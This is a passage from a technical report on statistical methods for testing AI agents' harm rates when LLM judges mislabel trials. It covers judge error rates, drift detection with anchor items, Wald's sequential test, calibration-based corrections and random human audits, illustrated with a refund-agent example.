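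In one comparison, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision. The attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest adjusted rate. It tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, and the judge could mistake a failed attempt for a success each time.

They conclude that judges do little better than chance in adversarial evaluations. This holds for the responses they labelled, but not necessarily for a whole campaign. A judge had already flagged all of these responses, so the audit excluded most of the obvious refusals, which are the easiest to label. Because people labelled no unflagged responses, the audit also can't give the first judge's TPR or FPR. Multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision does give the share of trials that are both flagged and harmful, which is a lower limit on the harm rate. For the running example's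 judge and an acceptable agent, that limit is 2.88% × 31%, or 0.9%.

Overall accuracy can hide the opposite fault, a scorer that never detects compliance. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, the smallest judge, Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with a stronger reference judge on 78% of the responses but labelled none compliant. The reference judge labelled 128 compliant, and the smaller judge labelled 96 of these evasions and 32 refusals. In 78 of the 128, the attack had asked for the harmful content as fiction or history. With such a scorer, the running example would pass every agent at trial 72.

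Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a judge uses each label. This check requires no human labeling and would have exposed this judge at once. The formal version applies to a label only when another judge gives that label to at least 10% of responses. At harm rates of 1% to 5%, the evaluator should therefore run the formal version on a calibration set with added harmful trials.

### Why error rates may not carry over

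An evaluator who lacks the resources for 1,000 new conversations will want to reuse an old calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the share of harmful trials differs between the old set and the new campaign, provided the scorer's true and false positive rates stay the same. For the same reason, the evaluator can oversample harmful trials in the calibration set.

A scorer's error rates can change when the conversations do. Suppose a scorer catches 95% of openly made wrongful refunds but only half of those that the agent describes as goodwill credits. If nine in ten harmful trials in the calibration set are open refunds, the estimated true positive rate (TPR) is about 90%. The developer then fixes the open refunds, leaving only goodwill credits among the harmful trials. The scorer hasn't changed, but its TPR is now 50%. If the scorer raises no false alarms, an agent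 with a 5% harm rate has an observed rate of 2.5% and passes about half the time.

In FAR.AI's sample, the scorer missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. Its FPR was 7.6% for chemical threats and below 3% in every other domain. The FPR can also vary between prompts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that almost all the jailbreaks a judge reported on the 20 hardest prompts were false positives, which made up about 1.4% of responses. At that rate, a trial of 100 attempts at such a prompt has about a 76% chance of producing at least one false positive.

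In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction learned in one domain works in another. They asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains including mathematics, coding and summarisation. They fitted a formula to adjust a judge's probabilities in one domain and applied it in another, for 1,176 combinations of judges, domains and answer sets. In the main experiment, a standard two-parameter adjustment made the probabilities less accurate in 34% of transfers. A one-parameter adjustment fitted to 16 labels from the new domain did so in 9%. Much of this improvement came from using the simpler formula, which made the probabilities less accurate in only 13% of cases even when fitted in the original domain.

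Similar rates of correct answers in two domains are not enough to justify reusing a correction from one in the other. Afrin and Shihab prove that comparing these rates can fail completely as a check. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% probability of being correct and the other half 75%. In one domain these probabilities are accurate, while in another the answers given 25% are correct 75% of the time and vice versa. Half the answers are correct in both domains, so the comparison shows no difference. They also prove that no method can guarantee good calibration in a new domain without either labels from that domain or assumptions about how the domains are related.

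Their judges assessed correctness, and each domain had only 40 questions, so the percentages may not apply to harm scoring. Sixteen labels would be too few for the running example, because at a harm rate of 1%, 85% of such samples would contain no harmful trial. The evaluator should take new clean labels from a pilot with the system under test, where they are plentiful, and include harmful trials of every known type.

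### When the scorer changes during a campaign

A provider may update the model behind a judge without notice, or a colleague may edit its scoring prompt. If the FPR of a judge with a TPR of 0.90 then rises from 0.2% to 2%, the observed rate for an acceptable agent rises from 1.1% to 2.88%, and the test statistic drifts toward rejecting the agent instead of accepting it. The labels alone aren't enough to tell whether the judge or the agent has changed.

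Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with *anchors*, a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current judge scores again at regular intervals. A change in the system can't affect these old items, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. Li tests for such a move by betting, as in an anytime-valid test. Each rescored anchor multiplies a sum of imaginary money by

$$1 \pm \lambda\,(g - g_0)$$

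where g is the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g₀ is its average before monitoring began. One series of bets looks for higher scores and another for lower ones. A separate monitor watches the system's own scores for a fall in quality. If the anchors raise an alarm before that monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards, the method attributes the change to the judge. If only the monitor raises an alarm, it blames the system.

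Li ran 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition and introduced the change after item 300. Switching the judge to another Gemini model raised its scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored every five items, the method detected this change in all 60 streams of assistant responses and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams of either type.

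When the judge became more lenient, the method never attributed the change to the system, partly because a more lenient judge can't trigger an alarm about falling quality. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test. With a window of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of assistant responses and in all 120 streams of summaries. Too few anchors can lead to a wrong attribution, which can be worse than a missed alarm. In a test with an artificially harsh judge, the smaller anchor set revealed the change so slowly that the method attributed it to the system in 48 of 60 streams.

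Li also tried the common practice of running an ordinary significance test on recent anchor scores after each new score. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant responses where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

Li's schedule is too slow for the running example. The median delay was 498 items for the new model and 370 for the stricter prompt on assistant responses, and most campaigns would be over by then. But judging costs far less than running trials. Li's stronger judge cost about $0.0016 per short item, so rescoring 1,000 anchors would cost about $1.60, or somewhat more for long conversations. The evaluator can use the whole calibration set as anchors and rescore it before the campaign, after each batch and before announcing a verdict. If the FPR rises from 0.2% to 2%, false alarms in 1,000 clean anchors rise from about 2 to about 20.

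If the judge has changed, the evaluator can rescore all the saved conversations with one version and recalculate the log-likelihood ratio in the original order. The evaluator should choose the version based on its error rates on the calibration set, not on which verdict it gives.

Anchors can't be used to detect every problem. Li warns that a judge may change on only one topic, which is easy to miss with a small set of anchors on mixed topics, and that the human labels can become outdated if the standard for a good answer changes. A new fraud script may also produce conversations unlike any of the anchors. The judge may score those conversations inaccurately while its anchor scores stay the same, and detecting this requires new human labels from the campaign itself, for example from randomised audits.

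## Correcting the test for scoring error

### Known error rates

An evaluator who knows the scorer's error rates can easily correct for them. The judge in the earlier example catches 90% of harmful trials and flags 2% of clean ones, so it labels 2.88% of an acceptable agent's trials as harmful and 6.4% of an unacceptable agent's. The evaluator enters these two rates into Wald's test in place of 1% and 5%. The boundaries stay at ±2.944 because they depend only on the test's planned error rates.

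A harmful label now adds ln(0.064/0.0288) = 0.80 to the sum instead of 1.61, and a clean label subtracts 0.037. An agent with no harmful labels passes at trial 80, and each harmful label postpones the pass by about 23 trials. The agent fails if it gets a fourth harmful label by trial 10, a fifth by trial 33 or a sixth by trial 56. Under the original rule, it failed if it got a second harmful label by trial 8.

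The redesigned test brings both error rates back to about 5%, but it takes longer. Wald's formula gives these averages for scorers of different quality:

| Scorer | Observed rates to test | Expected trials, acceptable system | Expected trials, unacceptable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1% and 5% | 107 | 64 |
| TPR 0.60, FPR 0 | 0.6% and 3% | 181 | 108 |
| TPR 0.90, FPR 2% | 2.88% and 6.4% | 206 | 160 |
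| TPR 0.90, FPR 10% | 10.8% and 14% | 581 | 539 |
| TPR 0.90, FPR 30% | 30.6% and 33% | about 2,010 | about 1,980 |

The extra trials make up for information that the scorer loses. The gap between the two observed rates is

$$q_1 - q_0 = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(p_1-p_0)$$

For the judge with an FPR of 2%, the gap shrinks only from 4 points to 3.52. Most of the loss comes from the false alarms, which arrive at almost the same rate whether the agent is good or bad and so add noise without evidence. If TPR equals FPR, the gap is zero. Every label then has a likelihood ratio of 1, the sum never leaves zero, and no number of trials or choice of boundaries can help. (A scorer whose TPR is below its FPR is still useful, because the evaluator can swap its labels.)

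Whether the redesign is worthwhile depends on the price of a trial. At $200 per trial, the redesign's 206 trials cost about $41,200, compared with $21,400 for 107 correctly labelled trials. For an acceptable agent, having people label every trial is cheaper unless each label costs more than about $185. The redesign makes more sense when trials are cheap or human labels are slow.

The redesigned test also relies heavily on the assumed error rates. Suppose the evaluator plans for an FPR of 2% but the true rate is 3%. By Wald's formula, the test then fails 28% of acceptable agents. If the true rate is 1%, it passes 17% of unacceptable ones. A calibration set with 900 clean trials measures an FPR of 2% only to within about 0.9 percentage points, so errors of nearly one point are realistic.

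### Error rates known within bounds

An evaluator who knows only a range for each error rate can design the test for the worst case. A false fail is most likely when both TPR and FPR are at the top of their ranges, and a false pass when both are at the bottom. The two rates to test are therefore

$$q_0^{\max} = \text{FPR}_{\max}(1-p_0) + \text{TPR}_{\max}\,p_0$$

$$q_1^{\min} = \text{FPR}_{\min}(1-p_1) + \text{TPR}_{\min}\,p_1$$

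A higher observed rate never lowers the chance of failing, so a test that meets its limits at these two rates also meets them for every scorer within the bounds.

If the TPR is between 85% and 95% and the FPR is between 1.5% and 2.5%, the test compares observed failure rates of 3.4% and 5.7%. In the worst case, it then averages 484 trials for an acceptable agent and 413 for an unacceptable one. If the TPR is in fact 90% and the FPR is 2%, an acceptable agent takes about 350 trials, compared with 206 if the evaluator had known those values.

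When the highest rate for an acceptable system reaches the lowest rate for an unacceptable one, the hypotheses overlap. An acceptable agent whose scorer raises many false alarms can then produce the same labels as an unacceptable agent whose scorer misses many harmful trials, so no test based on the labels can separate them. In the running example, with the TPR known to be 90%, the hypotheses overlap if the FPR could be anywhere between 0.1% and 3.9%.

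The size of the calibration set therefore decides whether a campaign is possible at all. The next table assumes that the TPR is exactly 90%, that the scorer raised no false alarms in calibration, and that the FPR lies between zero and its 95% upper bound:

| Clean calibration trials | Upper bound on FPR | Expected trials, acceptable system | Expected trials, unacceptable system |
|---|---|---|---|
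| 80 or fewer | 3.7% or more | no test possible | no test possible |
| 100 | 2.95% | about 4,700 | about 4,470 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 419 | 341 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 188 | 132 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 149 | 98 |

Labelling another 100 existing clean conversations thus saves over 4,000 trials. But the bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, which adds to the test's false-fail rate. To keep the total at 5%, the evaluator can allow 2.5% for the bound and 2.5% for the test.

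#### A bound on the share of wrong labels

The statistician Peter Huber studied a less specific bound in 1965. His robust version of Wald's test assumes only that the data come from a distribution close to one of the two it was designed to distinguish. It limits how much evidence any one observation can contribute, so that a few corrupted observations can't determine the result.

In *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, Saha and Ramdas (2024) point out that Huber gave no practical way to set the boundaries for a chosen error rate. They turn his test into an anytime-valid one that rejects when the product of the limited ratios reaches 1/α. The new test still controls its false-rejection rate if the corruption depends on earlier results, as it might when a human rater becomes stricter during the day.

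For harmful and clean labels, closeness means the observed rate q is within ε of the true rate p. If ε is 1 point, the evaluator must test 2% against 4%. A harmful label then multiplies the ratio by 2 instead of 5, and the campaign averages 418 trials for an acceptable agent and 334 for an unacceptable one in the worst case. Saha and Ramdas require ε to be less than half the distance between the hypotheses, or 2 points here, because the widened hypotheses would otherwise overlap.

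This bound is a poor choice when the evaluator knows more about the scorer. The judge with an FPR of 2% shifts an acceptable agent's rate by 1.88 points, so ε must be at least that large. The test then compares 2.88% with 3.12% and needs about 27,000 trials, whereas it needed only 206 with the same judge when the error rates were known. It needs more trials because the bound has to allow for shifts in either direction, even though this judge makes both kinds of agent look worse.

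A worst-case test can also be slow when the labels contain fewer errors than the bound allows. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) develops an adaptive sequential test for data with finitely many possible values. The test is designed to match its speed to the data's true distribution.

#### A similar bound for rerun agents

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, prove a related limit for a different source of error. They assess changes to an AI agent, such as a stricter safety gate, by restoring saved states from old runs and letting the agent continue under the new rule. A restored run may behave differently from a live one, and γ bounds this difference. γ doesn't cover scorer error, because a fixed mechanical checker labels the harm.

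If γ is large enough to hide the whole gap between the agent's harm rate and the limit, no valid test can certify a safe change more often than it might certify an unsafe one. Otherwise, the paper's lower bound on the expected number of runs has the same form as Wald's, and sequential probability ratio tests approach it as the permitted error rates go to zero. The paper therefore doesn't provide a ready-made test for a faulty scorer.

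Its mathematics still applies if we read γ as a bound on the difference between q and p. With γ at 1 point, the lower limit for certifying an agent with a 1% harm rate is about 160 trials, compared with 418 above, and certification becomes impossible at 4 points rather than 2. Both figures differ because Zhao and colleagues require the test to stay within its false-pass limit whatever the error, but to pass good agents reliably only when there is no error. An evaluator who cares mainly about false passes may find this a reasonable compromise.

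### Error rates estimated from a calibration set

Instead of turning the calibration results into hard bounds, the evaluator can include their uncertainty in the test. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for a campaign with a fixed number of trials. Their null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe, so the error they control first is the false pass. In the running example, the evaluator estimates the observed rate of an unacceptable system as

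$$\hat q_1 = \widehat{\text{FPR}} + (\widehat{\text{TPR}}-\widehat{\text{FPR}})\,p_1$$

and passes the tested system only if its share of harmful labels is below

$$\hat q_1 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat q_1(1-\hat q_1)}{n} + p_1^2\,\frac{\widehat{\text{TPR}}(1-\widehat{\text{TPR}})}{m_1} + (1-p_1)^2\,\frac{\widehat{\text{FPR}}(1-\widehat{\text{FPR}})}{m_0}}$$

Here n is the number of trials in the campaign, and the calibration set has m₁ harmful and m₀ clean trials. The first term under the root is the campaign's sampling error. The other two come from estimating the TPR and FPR, and they make the threshold stricter when the calibration set is small.

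Suppose the evaluator runs 400 trials and calibrates the judge on 900 clean and 100 harmful trials. The judge should label 6.4% of an unacceptable agent's trials harmful. The threshold is 4.2%, so an agent passes with at most 16 harmful labels. The false-fail rate is then about 8%. It would be about 4% if the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly. Feng and colleagues call this difference the *oracle gap*.

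By the normal approximation, bringing both of the test's error rates down to 5% takes about 170 trials with correct labels (the exact plan has 181), 370 when the scorer's error rates are known, and 460 when they are estimated from this calibration set. With a tenth of the calibration trials, the evaluator can't reach 5%, because more campaign trials don't improve the estimate of the FPR. Even an unlimited campaign would fail about 23% of acceptable agents.

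Feng and colleagues describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures. If a judge with an FPR of 2% raises no false alarms on 100 clean calibration trials, the formula sets the FPR to exactly zero, with no uncertainty. With 100 harmful calibration trials and 400 trials in the campaign, the threshold then drops to 2.8%, and an acceptable agent fails about half the time.

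The other limitation is that the sample size is fixed. An evaluator who compares the share of harmful labels with this threshold after every batch will pass too many bad systems, as with any test designed for a single look. To stop early, the evaluator needs a sequential design such as the worst-case version of Wald's test.

#### When human labels alone do better

The calibration set already contains human labels. If its trials are a random sample from the tested system, the evaluator could ignore the judge and test the harm rate on those labels directly. Feng and colleagues prove that, for large samples, using the judge gives fewer false fails than this only if

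$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[p_1^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{p} + (1-p_1)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-p}\right]$$

where p is the true harm rate of the system that ought to pass. For the running example's judge and an acceptable agent, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 4.1, so the human labels alone are better. Even a judge that raised no false alarms would need a TPR above 96%, and one that caught every harmful trial would need an FPR below 1.1%.

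The experiments in *Noisy but Valid* look more favourable to judges because failures are much more common in them. One of the main simulations has a failure limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. At that limit, the same judge easily satisfies the condition for a system with a failure rate of 20%. When harms are rare, a random calibration set contains too few harmful trials to measure the TPR, and those few are more useful as direct evidence about the system.

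### Two ways to correct an estimate

The same calibration data can also correct an estimate of the harm rate. *Misclassification correction*, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, solves the observed-rate formula for p:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q - \widehat{\text{FPR}}}{\widehat{\text{TPR}}-\widehat{\text{FPR}}}$$

If the evaluator has measured a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, an observed rate of 2.88% gives a corrected rate of 1%. With the same TPR, the corrected rate is 1.6% if the measured FPR is 1.5%, and negative if it is 3%.

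*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge's harm rate using a random sample of the campaign's trials that people have labeled. The evaluator calculates how much the judge overstates the harm rate in that sample and subtracts that amount from the judge's rate across all trials. This method doesn't use the TPR or FPR. Suppose the judge flags 2.88% of all trials, and in a random sample of 1,000 it flags 29 while people find 10 harmful. The judge overstates the rate by 1.9 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 0.98%.

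A tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ:

$$\hat p = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\hat q_{\text{all}} - \hat q_{\text{sample}})$$

The first term is the harm rate among the human labels. If the judge flags a larger share of trials in the whole campaign than in the sample, the sample probably contains too few harmful trials, and the second term adjusts for this. With many unlabelled trials, the best λ for the running example's judge and an acceptable agent is 0.31, almost exactly the judge's precision at that agent's harm rate.

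According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the tuned version is the most precise of the three for large samples and misclassification correction the least. Its variance formulas give the following numbers of human labels for equal precision, if the evaluator has a random calibration sample and unlimited judge labels:

| Method | Labels needed at p = 1% | Labels needed at p = 5% |
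|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100 | 100 |
| Misclassification correction | 265 | 63 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 207 | 50 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 73 | 39 |

At a harm rate of 1%, the first two corrections are worse than ignoring the judge, because its false alarms add more noise than information. The tuned version saves 27% of the labels, which is within the limit given by a theorem cited in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026). Under that theorem, such a correction can save at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This condition holds here, because the judge labels 98% of conversations correctly and an acceptable agent behaves correctly in 99%.

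Efficient Inference also compares the methods on real preferences between chatbot answers. The tuned version's intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and had close to the intended coverage, while those from misclassification correction were 0.76 to 0.96 wide. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is small when a judge is only slightly better than chance, as the judges in this comparison often were.

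With very few human labels, restricting the estimated TPR and FPR can help. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) fit the harm rate, TPR and FPR together, but keep the TPR and FPR each within a 75% credible interval from the labelled data. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the trials by the judge's confidence. Intervals that exclude the true TPR or FPR introduce bias. The method estimates the harm rate but doesn't provide a stopping rule.

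#### Reusing a correction for another system

A practical advantage of misclassification correction is that the evaluator can reuse the error rates for another system, but this works only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. For biology answers, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.53 when it scored the model Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 when it scored Gemma 3. (The judge labels correct answers, but the difference is the same if it labels wrong ones.) In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident but wrong ranking.

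The error from a reused correction grows in proportion to 1/(TPR − FPR), so a small mismatch causes a much larger error when the judge is weak. In one of Fiedler's simulations with a weak judge and a large mismatch, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR separately for each system, with an interval for the difference. This requires some human labels for every system, which reduces the amount of labeling saved.

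### Random human audits during the campaign

The corrections so far either assume that the scorer's error rates are stable or need a random sample of human labels, usually of a size fixed in advance. Random audits let the evaluator collect human labels during the campaign and stop early without assuming anything about the scorer. After the judge scores a trial, the evaluator chooses an audit probability π and, with that probability, has a person label the trial too. The audit probability may depend on the judge's score and on all earlier results, but not on the trial's own human label, and it must never be zero.

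Each trial then contributes

$$Z = m + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y-m)$$

where m is a prediction of the human label based on the judge's score, Y is the human label (1 for harmful, 0 for clean), and R is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π is the *inverse-probability correction*. If the evaluator audits one unflagged trial in ten, each audited one stands for ten.

The judge's errors make Z noisier but don't bias it. A trial with true label Y is audited with probability π, so R/π averages 1 and Z averages m + (Y − m) = Y, whatever the prediction m was. This holds even if the judge is updated without notice halfway through the campaign.

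In a simple example, m is zero and people audit every flagged trial and a tenth of the others. In 1,000 trials of an acceptable agent, the judge flags about 29, and people find 9 of these harmful. The remaining 971 contain about one harmful trial. The audit includes it one time in ten, and it then counts as ten harmful trials. The estimate therefore averages 10 harmful trials in 1,000 and uses about 126 human labels.

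The evaluator can bet on the values of Z in an anytime-valid test and stop when either series of bets reaches 20 units. The test's validity now depends on the random draws, which the evaluator controls, and on the human labels being correct. If the human labelers also mistake a polite promise for a payout, the audits will contain the same error.

#### The smallest number of audits for a pass

An evaluator who assumes nothing about the judge can pass an agent only after ruling out the possibility that the judge has missed nearly every harmful trial and that 5% of the unflagged trials are harmful. With a false-pass rate of 5%, this takes at least 59 clean human labels, the same minimum as without a judge. Wald's test averages only 107 correctly labelled trials for an acceptable agent, so audits can reduce that number by at most about half.

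Audits can also make the campaign much longer. If the evaluator audits only a tenth of the unflagged trials, each harmful trial the audits find gives a Z of 10, and the bet must be small enough that such a result can't take the money below zero. In the simple version with m at zero, each trial with no harm found raises the money by at most 0.5%, compared with 5.3% if people label every trial. A pass therefore takes at least 598 trials instead of 59, which would cost almost $120,000 at $200 per trial. Random audits suit campaigns with cheap trials and expensive labels.

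#### Three audit methods from November 2026

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* presents a method that learns during the campaign which trials people should label. The method first audits at a constant rate, then more often where the human label is harder to predict. It also learns how much weight to give each judge, so a judge whose scores are consistently too high does no lasting damage. The resulting confidence sequence is valid however inaccurate the judges are.

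The method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. That was 21% fewer than the best competing method, which needed about 1,100. An interval that wide would usually include both of the running example's design rates, and a useful width for rare harms would take many more labels. The guarantee also assumes that the trials are independent draws from an unchanging source.

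*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines judges whose accuracy depends on what the agent did. It cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. If two agents succeed equally often, the one that takes more steps would therefore get a lower score.

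They derive the bias from reusing old error rates. In the terms used here, it is

$$\frac{p\,(\text{TPR}_{\text{new}}-\text{TPR}_{\text{old}}) + (1-p)(\text{FPR}_{\text{new}}-\text{FPR}_{\text{old}})}{\text{TPR}_{\text{old}}-\text{FPR}_{\text{old}}}$$

If longer conversations raise the FPR of the running example's judge from 2% to 3%, an acceptable agent's corrected harm rate is 2.1% instead of 1%. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority may not help, because the majority is wrong even more often than a single answer on conversations that the judge usually gets wrong.

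In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, a reused correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 repetitions. Random audits kept the average error of every agent's estimate below 0.3 points. Ameur and colleagues also tried separate corrections for 48 kinds of run. When they increased the calibration labels from 600 to 4,800, the share of tested runs belonging to a kind with enough labels rose from 21% to 80%, and the typical error fell from 18.8 to 7.7 points. Auditing 12% of the runs gave a typical error of about 2 points.

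Where calibration labels are missing, they recommend reporting a range of possible rates. If 20% of an agent's runs are of a kind that the calibration set doesn't cover, the range is 20 points wide. For the refund agent, if 4% of conversations were of such a kind, the range would be 4 points wide, which is the gap between the two design rates.

They also simulated an evaluator who keeps checking ordinary 95% intervals during an audit. The intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of 3,000 runs, compared with 99.5% for their confidence sequence. The confidence sequence was wider, however, and it requires an unchanging agent and independently drawn tasks.

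Zhou, Xie and Liu study how to decide whether an update raised a model's accuracy by more than a set tolerance, lowered it by more than that tolerance, or did neither. Their method runs four one-sided betting tests on the same human labels. Each test rejects its hypothesis when its wealth reaches 2/α, which is 40 for an error rate of 5%, because a wrong decision requires falsely rejecting at least one of two true hypotheses.

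The usual rule for choosing which cases to label, *Neyman allocation*, labels each case with a probability proportional to how uncertain its outcome is, which minimises the variance of an estimate. It therefore rarely labels cases where the judge is confident. But if the judge is wrong on one of these cases and it is labelled, dividing by the small labelling probability produces a very large correction, and the bets have to stay small in case this happens. Zhou and colleagues' main finding is a different rule, which sets a minimum labelling probability for each case in proportion to how far its outcome could fall short of the prediction.

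The difference is large for the refund agent. If the agent is acceptable, an unflagged conversation has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and a flagged one has a 31% chance, so Neyman allocation would audit flagged conversations about 14 times as often. But to pass the agent, the evaluator has to guard against harm that the judge missed, and an unflagged conversation can turn out worse than expected by a larger margin. Zhou and colleagues' rule therefore gives unflagged conversations a higher minimum audit probability than flagged ones.

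In simulations and on two question-answering datasets, this method needed fewer labels in total than every alternative, with the largest advantage on MMLU-Pro. Under Neyman allocation, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels needed, although an evaluator would expect a better judge to reduce it. The method draws cases from a fixed pool that the judge has already scored, so it saves human labels but not trials.

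### Choosing a correction

The choice depends mainly on what the evaluator knows about the scorer and on whether trials or human labels cost more. The trial numbers below are for the running example, with the judge that catches 90% of harmful trials and flags 2% of clean ones unless the table says otherwise:

| What the evaluator knows | Suitable method | Trials or labels needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
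| TPR and FPR, almost exactly | Wald's test at the observed rates | 206 trials on average at p = 1%, 160 at 5% | An FPR that is off by one point |
| A range for each error rate | Wald's test at the worst-case rates | 149 and 98 trials if 1,000 clean calibration trials gave no false alarm | Ranges so wide that the hypotheses overlap |
| Estimates from a calibration set, with a fixed number of trials | Variance-corrected threshold of Feng and colleagues | About 460 trials with 900 clean and 100 harmful calibration trials | Poor accuracy for rare false alarms, and no early stopping |
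| Little about the scorer, but trials are cheap | Random audits with an anytime-valid test | At least 59 human labels for a pass, and often many more trials | Errors in the human labels |
| Little about the scorer, and trials are expensive | Human labels for every trial, with Wald's original test | 107 and 64 trials on average | Errors in the human labels, and slow labelling |
| TPR and FPR are about equal | A different scorer or human labels | No number of trials is enough with this scorer | Mistaking a long campaign for strong evidence |
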